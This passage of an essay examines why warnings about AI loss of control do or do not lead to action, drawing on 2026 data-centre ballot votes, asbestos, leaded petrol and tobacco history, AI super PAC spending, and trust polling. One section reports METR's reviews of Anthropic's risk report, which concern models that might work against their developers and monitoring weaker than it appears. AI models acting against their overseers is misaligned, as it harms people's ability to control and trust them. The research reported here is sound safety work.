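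Ease explains the number of votes better than it explains the results. Campaigners probably chose places where they expected to win, so 40 out of 41 would exaggerate national feeling. But Stanciuc cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports big majorities against. By comparison, most people don't test their homes for radon, although that is easy too.

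Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine measures where it did not. One very small town, Harwood, accounts for much of that difference. The restrictive side got only about 25% there, and it averaged about 69% in the other eight measures. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that voters reacted more strongly when they could picture what they were voting on.

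The votes cannot isolate the effect of visibility, because data centres differ from radon in several ways. Their harms are local as well as visible, a company is responsible, and somebody else pays most of the cost of prevention. Together these features can clearly move people to act, but some might matter more than others. A better test would be a state ballot measure requiring independent safety tests of AI models. Voting on it would be just as easy, but voters would have no nearby building to object to.

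It is also unclear how much the election had to do with AI itself. Lundry thinks it was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of that problem voters could see. In the NBC poll, 56% called "AI and data centres" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but because the poll combined the two, we can't tell which they meant. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cautions that statewide victories rarely depend on one issue, and that voters were also worried about food prices, corruption and immigration enforcement.

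### Concrete and catastrophic messages

Message tests can provide a more controlled comparison than elections. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose respondents ranked jobs and children above extinction, wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

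Because this method makes people choose between messages, they can't call every one important. But the scores are only relative, so the top message might move very few people to act, and the bottom one might still move some. Each theme's score also rests on only three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme's average was neutral. The paper's abstract says extinction ranked last among all demographic groups, but in the detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

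A message about jobs is more concrete than one about extinction, but it also describes something that people may consider more likely and more relevant to their own lives. To separate these influences, researchers could write a vivid and an abstract version of the same warning about loss of control, randomly assign people to read one of them, and count how many in each group sign a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists warned of it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. This suggests that people pay more attention to a named victim than to a warning that everyone is in danger. But the evidence rests on the timing of one wave of news, and people who search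 for regulation are not necessarily calling for it.

They consider a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. They credit it with influencing opinion and policy, even though full-scale nuclear war had never happened. They reply that audiences knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. If they are right, a smaller AI disaster might help people imagine the larger one they are being warned about.

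In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, however, headlines about catastrophe did make readers consider AI more capable of causing one. People can evidently find such a warning more believable and still consider a message about jobs a better reason to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their results that campaigners should concentrate on everyday harms. They expect this to make AI a more important political issue and create demand for measures that also reduce its larger risks. Their data support the focus on everyday harms but do not test whether it would have these effects. Their focus groups give some reason for doubt, since participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

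Ancillotti and colleagues likewise advise against describing antibiotic resistance as a slowly emerging disaster, because they think this makes people feel less personally at risk. Their evidence is even weaker, since they listened to how 23 people talked and did not compare the effects of different messages.

The data-centre votes show that everyday harms can lead to binding rules, which is encouraging for campaigners who want to start from such harms. But the rules cover only the harms that voters complained about, and a campaign about children and chatbots might likewise produce a law limited to that subject.

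## Whether money at stake keeps warnings from being acted on

People who voted against data centres expected others to bear most of the cost, but AI companies would have to pay for many of the precautions against loss of control themselves. This gives them a reason to resist even good warnings. The makers of asbestos, leaded petrol and cigarettes had the same reason, and kept selling their products for decades after credible warnings. These cases show how companies resist sound warnings, but they are not evidence of how often warnings turn out to be right.

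### Asbestos

The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope the particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that policymakers ignored this report and two similar ones in 1909 and 1910, though nobody had refuted them. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The patient had said that nine workmates from the same room had all died at about 30. The inquiry did not check the story and left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, perhaps because the doctor added that factories were now taking more care over the dust.

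American and Canadian insurers, who would lose money if the dust was dangerous, acted sooner, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, after a study of 363 workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. But officials brought only two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968.

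The asbestos companies' own resistance is clearest from the 1950s onward. Turner Brothers, which ran an asbestos factory in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. Doll found that those with 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. In the United States, a manufacturer refused to show Irving Selikoff its records, so he used trade union records instead. He examined 392 long-serving workers and found that 339 had asbestosis. Asbestos cartels also slowed the spread of substitutes. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999. According to a Dutch estimate, the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer asbestos victims if it had banned the material in 1965 instead of 1993.

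Money explains only part of this century of delay. Bartrip's *Too little too late* (1998) reports that historians broadly agree regulation came long after people understood the hazard, and that they blame medical scientists and factory inspectors as well as manufacturers. The diseases also took 10 to 40 years to appear. Factories were usually less dusty by then, so at any time a company could say that past conditions had made the workers sick and that current conditions were safe, and nobody could disprove this for another few decades.

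### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 the compound killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and made dozens more ill. The US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. At the conference, a representative of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it a gift of God. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

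A government committee then examined 252 people, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but it warned that wider use might cause harm that a short study could not detect, and it asked for more publicly funded research. The government instead left the research to the industry, and for about 40 years most of it came from a University of Cincinnati laboratory funded by lead and car companies. The laboratory's director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical adviser. He held that lead occurred naturally in the body, that small amounts did no damage, and that anyone who wanted restrictions had to prove otherwise.

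Clair Patterson, a geochemist, did the most to undermine this view. He had used measurements of lead to calculate the age of the Earth, and had found that lead from the surroundings contaminated almost every sample. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried roughly 100 times the natural amount of lead. If so, the level Kehoe regarded as normal was a result of pollution, and studies that compared petrol workers with the general public were comparing two contaminated groups. Patterson lost research funding, and the National Research Council left him off its 1971 panel on lead in the air.

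When the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in 1973, Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had not proved that lead from petrol harmed anyone. In 1976 an appeals court ruled five to four that the EPA could act on a significant risk without waiting for that proof. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after the conference. By then the car industry's interests had changed, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers had begun fitting in the 1970s to meet limits on other pollutants. General Motors now needed petrol without the lead additive it had invented.

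### Tobacco

By the end of 1953, studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. On 4 January 1954 the leading American tobacco companies replied with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They denied that anyone had proved a link, promised to put their customers' health first, and announced a committee to fund research. The committee funded respectable scientists, but many of them worked on questions that had little to do with whether smoking caused disease.

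Tobacco companies admitted much more in private than in public. The top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A 1969 memo from the same firm included the line "Doubt is our product". The public learned of these documents only in the 1990s, through leaks and lawsuits. Opponents of climate policy later created doubt in similar ways, and opioid makers played down addiction.

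The industry also lobbied effectively. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring anything stronger. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, 55 years after the Frank Statement.

### Research and proof in the AI industry

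More money is at stake in AI than any of these industries had to defend. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports, citing a 2 November securities filing, that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate it would take about 13 years to earn that much, so the company needs to grow very quickly, and any delay to its next models would be expensive.

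There is little sign so far that AI companies are funding research that casts doubt on the danger, as the tobacco industry did. They do pay for much of the research on what their systems might do, and a Google vice president co-wrote the paper arguing that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. But they also publish a lot of evidence against themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spends about 60 pages on how the company's own models might work against people, and lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Kehoe's laboratory never published anything comparable about lead. However, it took about 40 years for outsiders to see the tobacco companies' private documents, and nobody has yet searched the AI companies' files in the same way.

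The demand for proof is easier to find. In the 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen called fears of AI killing people unscientific because those who hold them offer no testable hypothesis. This resembles Benthall's complaint that nobody has specified the hazard. It is fair to ask researchers for a testable hypothesis, but much less reasonable to require proof before regulating, because the only conclusive proof of a permanent loss of control would be the event itself. The 1976 ruling on lead rejected this standard for a much less severe danger.

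AI companies could also use a faster version of the argument that protected asbestos. A laboratory result takes months to publish, and by then the company has usually released a new model with new safeguards, so it can say that the finding describes an old system. Sometimes this will be true, as it sometimes was of findings about dusty factories. But published tests will always lag behind the latest model, so this reply is never enough to show that the current one is safe.

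### Political spending in the 2026 elections

AI companies' leaders and investors spent heavily on the November 2026 US elections, although they did not all want the same thing. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

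The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network aimed to block state rules on AI and punish the legislators who promote them. It wants a single, light national standard that would override state laws, much as the 1965 cigarette law did. Its filing (Leading the Future, 2026) shows that it began the year with $39.3 million, raised another $25.2 million by the end of March, and had $51.1 million left after expenses. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic.

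| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to an associated non-profit |
| New York primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores, who lost |
| General election | Lost most of its competitive races | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |

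According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not go towards elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million in spending by the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups that want stricter rules, some of which get their money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The total is lower than Sataua's because the two rely on different trackers. Tobacco companies never faced an opponent with more election money than they had, let alone one whose main backer was a tobacco company.

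Both sides did badly in the race they cared about most, a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on the safety of the most powerful AI models, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Lasher used the victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them.

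After that, Leading the Future became cautious. Sledge's analysis of election filings in late October found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", by 51.1% to 46.7%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

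Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans on election night, and most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost too. Candidates on both sides of the argument about AI therefore did badly if they belonged to the unpopular party, so the results are little evidence that voters were rejecting the AI lobby. Many voters may not have known that AI money was involved, since The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI groups running advertisements that did not mention the technology.

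Lobbying can also work without winning elections. A state legislator who saw the industry spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and nobody would count that decision as an effect of the spending. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. On this view, the backlash against data centres has made lobbying harder for now, but the industry's influence could recover if voters lose interest. The industry can afford to keep trying. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left, and the $79 million that all the AI super PACs spent is about what Anthropic alone earned every ten hours in the third quarter.

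### What Anthropic withheld

The asbestos and tobacco companies did great damage by keeping data to themselves. AI companies also have the best evidence about their own systems. The clearest account of what they let outsiders see comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies, all four of which took part in the study. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

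In October METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an outside reader would suppose.

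Anthropic was less open about how quickly AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters for loss of control because faster progress leaves less time to find faults in one model before the next arrives. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

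METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on the redacted evidence.

The stated reason for the redactions is plausible, but it also serves the company's commercial interests. A research trick that doubles the speed of progress is dangerous if it spreads and valuable if it stays secret, so a company that cared only about safety would redact the same pages as one that cared only about profit. Nobody outside the company can tell the two motives apart. Whatever the motive, METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and the redactions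 prevent other researchers from checking which one is best.

The public also got a simpler account than METR did. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based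 on what it expected from future models.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is a good example of a warning being weakened at the first step. The statement was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty that made the private version worrying. Turner Brothers' directors did much worse when they tried to suppress Doll's findings altogether. Anthropic invited the evaluators in and let them publish an unwelcome verdict, but it did so voluntarily. Another company, or Anthropic itself in a worse year, could refuse.

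### Rivals and China

The comparison with tobacco fails most clearly over denial. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement that AI might cause human extinction, and in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, so AI companies could not easily claim later that they had not been warned.

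A company can admit a danger and still do little about it. Suppose five companies are racing to build a very powerful system. They all believe the chance of catastrophe is 10% if everyone races and 2% if everyone slows down. If only one company slows down, it loses its customers and the chance stays close to 10%. All five could therefore sincerely want a slowdown, but none would start one.

This argument is sound, but it only justifies refusing to slow down alone. It also implies that the companies should welcome a rule that binds all five, since that would get them from 10% to 2% without giving any of them an advantage. Support for such rules is therefore a fair test of a company's sincerity. Anthropic partly passes because it funds a campaign for binding rules, though strict rules might also benefit a large company by burdening smaller competitors. OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile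 with its warnings. Its chief executive signed the extinction statement, but its president became one of the largest donors to a network that wants light regulation.

People who oppose a rule for all American companies can argue instead about competition between countries. Gage lists the claim that regulation "helps China" among the beliefs of Leading the Future's backers. In the 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. AI does differ from asbestos here. France's 1997 asbestos ban protected French workers whether or not Canada went on mining it. (Canada complained to the World Trade Organization and lost.) But restraining its own AI developers does not protect a country from a system that escapes control somewhere else.

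However, the argument can't justify opposing every rule. If American companies are several months ahead, a three-week safety test would use up only part of their lead. Rules about reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers would hardly slow them down. Those who make the argument also tend to treat China's behaviour as fixed, even though China's leaders also have no obvious reason to want a system they can't control. If a system is likely to escape its developers' control, it matters much less which country builds it first.

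In AI, money seems to mute warnings less by leading people to deny the danger than by making each company and country feel unable to respond to it. Investors such as Andreessen deny the danger and also encourage that feeling. This may be a harder problem for people who give warnings than the one Doll and Patterson faced, because better evidence of the danger doesn't solve it. A minister who becomes more convinced that AI is dangerous may also become more determined to keep a rival from getting it first.

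### Benefits that need no campaign

The usefulness of a profitable technology can also weaken warnings about it, even when no company tries to suppress them. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1919 claim that asbestos could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s. In 1967, three years after most experts had accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, *The Lancet* argued that it "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". The journal did not need to be bribed to reach this view, because people could see the fires asbestos prevented, while most of the cancers were still decades away. Factory workers who needed their jobs had another reason to side with their employers.

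AI spreads its benefits much more widely. Someone who uses a chatbot to write reports, a pensioner whose savings include technology shares, and a finance minister hoping for growth would each lose a little if development slowed. They could all accept that AI is dangerous and still mute a warning by finding it slightly less urgent than they otherwise would. The surveys of other technologies showed that people do tend to see useful things as safer. Defence ministries that buy AI systems are in an even more awkward position, because the same government would have to regulate a supplier it depends on.

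Governments can still act on warnings when money is at stake. They regulate air travel strictly, even though almost everyone benefits from it. But passengers can avoid an airline that has crashes, which gives airlines a selfish reason to accept the rules. An AI company's customers can't escape a loss of control over AI by switching companies, since it could harm people who never used the product.

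Writing about asbestos, Gee and Greenberg proposed making companies pay for all the harm they cause, so that dangerous products become expensive. Profits at the asbestos company Turner Brothers peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost. In 1994 the company arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims. Such liability could encourage AI companies to prevent smaller accidents. It would do much less to prevent the worst ones, because nobody could sue after human extinction, and even in a lesser disaster a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

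## Whether distrust weakens or strengthens a warning

AI companies have commercial reasons to slant what they tell the public, and many people distrust them. This distrust could strengthen or weaken a warning. People who distrust the company that runs a dangerous system have more reason to worry about the system, but less reason to believe a warning that comes from the company itself.

With most older hazards, one group managed the danger and another warned about it. For instance, a power company ran the reactor and campaigners called it unsafe. People who trust the managers to control the danger worry less, while people who trust the warners worry more. Combining the two kinds of trust gives four predictions.

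| Trust in managers | Trust in warners | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | People believe the warning but leave the problem to the managers, and follow instructions if they get any |
| High | Low | People dismiss the warning |
| Low | High | People worry, and demand that somebody else take control |
| Low | Low | People don't know whom to believe, and go by their friends, their political party or their own experience |

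AI doesn't fit the table neatly, because the same companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build the systems, manage the danger and warn about it. Anyone who trusts such a company completely, or not at all, falls in the top or bottom row. The strongest response, in the third row, requires people either to listen to outsiders, such as academics and former employees, or to believe a company's warning while doubting that it can handle the danger.

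That second attitude is reasonable, because an admission that hurts the speaker is usually more believable than one that helps. Serazio argues that talk of extinction also works as a sales pitch. If it does, the warnings lose the extra credibility of an admission.

### What research on trust has found

The psychologists Bearth and Siegrist (2022) reviewed the role of trust in SARF in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework: A Normative Perspective on Trust?* They describe trust as a shortcut for people who cannot assess a danger themselves. For example, if one source blames cucumbers for a food poisoning outbreak and another blames sprouts, consumers tend to remember and follow the advice of the source they trust more. Among American agricultural advisers, those who trusted scientific sources more were more likely to believe in climate change.

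Trust in managers can have the opposite effect. A review of research on floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards found that people with more trust in the authorities were less willing to take precautions. They knew about the danger but expected the authorities to protect them. In a study of COVID-19, two kinds of trust pulled in different directions: people with high general trust saw less risk of infection, while those with high social trust saw more. (General trust is roughly a belief that things and people will turn out all right, and social trust is trust in particular people or institutions.)

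Bearth and Siegrist also point out that people's trust in an organisation depends on its role. They may trust a drug company's staff to develop safe medicines, but not to regulate them or to tell the public about the risks. A poll that asks whether people "trust AI companies" is therefore weak evidence of whether they would believe a warning from one.

Much of this evidence is correlational, and the influence can run the other way. People's values affect which sources on climate change they trust, so some of those who believe a warning may trust its source because they already agreed. Trust is also irrelevant to some hazards. In one study of public opinion while the British media were reporting on the risks of genetically modified food, concern rose without any change in trust in regulators. Bearth and Siegrist suggest that trust matters little when people think they know enough to judge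 for themselves, or when nobody is clearly responsible. Neither condition holds for loss of control of AI, since few people can judge the technical evidence and the companies responsible are well known.

Bearth and Siegrist found little evidence of a spiral in which distrust breeds more distrust, though many risk managers fear one and complain that the public trusts them less every year. A 2017 survey showed that trust in the national government had risen or held steady in most European countries, and Americans' confidence in scientists had been stable too. Americans had lost trust in political institutions, but less than they thought they had. These figures don't cover AI companies, which were barely part of public debate at the time. If American political institutions have to control AI, the decline in trust in them is the trend that matters most.

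Bearth and Siegrist object to treating distrust as a deficit that experts should correct, because this assumes that somebody knows which sources deserve trust. They would rather help people judge when to be sceptical. Similarly, persuading the public to trust AI companies more would be an improvement only if the companies deserved that trust.

### Germany after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Germany, about 9,000 kilometres away, sped up its plans to abandon nuclear power in response. American newspapers mostly presented the accident as an isolated natural disaster, while German ones discussed energy policy and alternatives to nuclear power.

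Bearth and Siegrist think distrust contributed to the German decision in two ways. People may have concluded that if operators in a country as advanced as Japan could not prevent a meltdown, German operators could not either. Politicians also feared that voters would stop trusting them if they kept defending nuclear power with elections approaching. Chancellor Angela Merkel had strongly supported nuclear power but now declared the remaining risk unacceptable, though she considered it small. If this is right, distrust can change policy before it develops, because politicians act to avoid it.

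The paper offers this as a plausible reading and does not test it. It also reports that people's acceptance of nuclear power fell more from a drop in perceived benefit than from a rise in perceived risk. A government ethics committee had assured Germans that renewable energy could replace the reactors quickly and cheaply, so there seemed little point in keeping them. Nobody has made a comparable promise about AI. A warning about the most powerful systems might get a stronger response if people believed that safer, more limited ones could provide most of the same benefits.

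Distrust can also strengthen concern that most scientists consider unfounded. An opinion column in The Manila Times (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believed genetically modified food was safe fell to 37% in 2014 and to 27% in 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe.

### Mad cow disease

In Britain, trust in the government first muted a warning and then collapsed. In 1986, government scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle. An expert working party reported in 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. The reassurance got much more attention than the caveat.

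In May 1990 the public learned that a pet cat had developed a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could spread to other species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer announced that beef was safe to eat. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist who wanted infected herds slaughtered, was ridiculed, including by a parliamentary committee. Beef sales fell, then largely recovered. This is roughly what the table predicts when people trust the managers more than the warners.

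On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. Beef sales immediately fell by about 40%, and the European Union banned British beef exports within a week. The new disease eventually killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

In October 2000, a public inquiry into BSE (mad cow disease) led by the judge Lord Phillips found that the British government had not lied. Ministers and officials had sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote, and they had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed when the truth came out and stopped believing what the government told them about risk.

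The reassurance may also have done physical harm by weakening a precaution the government had already taken. In 1989 the government had banned the use of cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs in human food, in case BSE could infect people. The inquiry found that the government had not explained this possibility to the people who carried out and enforced the rules. Slaughterhouse workers who thought the ban was a formality had little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord.

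AI companies report that their current models pose little risk but that later ones could be catastrophic. Such a statement can be sincere, and even correct, and still mislead people who hear only the first half. However, the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger, so after a disaster people could hardly complain that nobody had told them, and would be more likely to ask why the companies had carried on.

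### Fracking and carbon removal

Broken assurances about one technology can make people doubt assurances about another. UKERC's *Fracking may have impacted public trust in new technologies* (2021) describes workshops that researchers held in Cardiff and Norfolk in 2018 about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air, such as capturing it with machines or spreading crushed rock that absorbs it. The organisers never mentioned fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release gas or oil, but participants kept bringing it up, and many of their comments amounted to "But they told us it was safe!"

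Cox, Pidgeon and Spence (2022), in *But they told us it was safe!*, interpret this as a ripple effect of the kind SARF describes. Participants thought that scientists, companies and politicians had pushed fracking through without listening to them, and expected the same to happen again. They made the connection to fracking even for methods that involve no drilling, which suggests that it had more to do with the people in charge than with the technology. They also lived hundreds of miles from any fracking site, so their opinions of it came from what they had heard.

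The researchers call their conclusions very preliminary because they were reanalysing workshops designed for another purpose. UKERC's *Fracking controversy 'spills over' to other technologies* (2023) reports that they then tested the idea on a nationally representative sample. When prompted to think about fracking, nearly half of those who had heard of it said it counted against deep geothermal energy, which also requires drilling. Hydrogen made with electricity benefited from the comparison because people saw it as different from fracking. Most people still accepted geothermal energy, but on conditions, such as transparency and tight control, that they thought fracking had failed to meet.

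Better explanations would probably not have prevented the distrust. Williams, Macnaghten and colleagues (2015), in *Framing 'fracking'*, held focus groups in the north of England and found that ignorance could not explain people's unease. Cox and colleagues, quoted in Drill or Drop's *Fracking fears hit public trust in climate technologies* (2021), advise carbon removal developers not to play down the risks, even though they may be tempted to while the science is uncertain.

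None of these studies concerned AI, but people may well judge AI by their experience of social media, particularly since Google and Meta are prominent in both industries. If so, people would be less inclined to believe an AI company's assurances, for reasons that have little to do with the company itself. The hydrogen result suggests that a company could also gain from its rivals' failures if the public saw it as clearly different from them.

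### Whom people believe about AI

Gallup (2026) found that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, and that this trust has declined. Among adults under 30, 47% now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI tenth for distrust among 198 categories of business. Trust in the industry peaked in October 2025 and then weakened, while use of AI kept growing. Distrust evidently doesn't stop people from using a product, so their use of AI is a poor guide to how worried they are about it.

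Americans don't trust the government much more. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 American adults, CBS News (2026) found that most doubted the government would make sure AI is used appropriately. In a 2025 Cicero Institute poll cited by Echo Group, 38% of people trusted scientists and researchers most to develop AI, while 6% chose the government. When Echo Group asked in its own survey who should have the most say in AI development, independent scientists came only slightly ahead, with 29% against 24% each for technology companies and regulators. Scientists therefore have an advantage over others who warn about AI, but not an overwhelming one. Both questions were about who should develop or steer AI, and someone might want scientists in charge without believing what they say about extinction.

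Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asians as the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI, and North Americans and Europeans as more sceptical. A warning from outside government should therefore cause less alarm in Southeast Asia than in the United States. But Southeast Asians would probably take a warning from their own government more seriously than Americans would take one from theirs.

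### Whether industry warnings seem sincere

Most Americans accept AI leaders' warnings about the danger. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which a majority agreed that AI could destroy humanity. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll published the same month, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. We would expect much lower figures if people had dismissed the warnings as marketing.

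People can believe that AI is dangerous without believing that its makers are sincere. Someone could think that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors, and still be frightened by films, academics' warnings or news of AI agents hacking into other companies. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, as saying that some executives defend the warnings as genuine concern. The article adds that the warnings could backfire on the companies by encouraging voters to demand regulation. That risk is some evidence that the executives are sincere, though they might also expect to help write the rules.

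The closest evidence on how people separate the two roles comes from *Focus Poll* (2026), by the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies. It showed respondents Elon Musk's statements that AI threatens civilisation and is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Musk is unusually divisive, so the result may not apply to other executives. Still, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters don't trust AI companies' leaders in general to make decisions in society's best interests.

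Many Americans therefore seem to be in the third row of the table, even though the companies managing the danger are also the ones warning about it. They believe the danger is real and doubt that the companies can be left to deal with it. On this evidence, distrust of the industry strengthens its warnings more than it weakens them, at least as measured by how concerned people are. A randomised experiment could test this more directly by giving people the same warning from an AI executive, a university scientist or an engineer who had resigned, then asking how worried they were and whether they thought the speaker meant it.

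### The split between liberals and conservatives

In the United States, concern about AI has begun to divide along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The gap opened almost entirely because liberals became more worried.

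Other surveys help show when the parties diverged. They include a Pew Research Center survey described in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), and two YouGov surveys, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

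| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| October 2025 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that some technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
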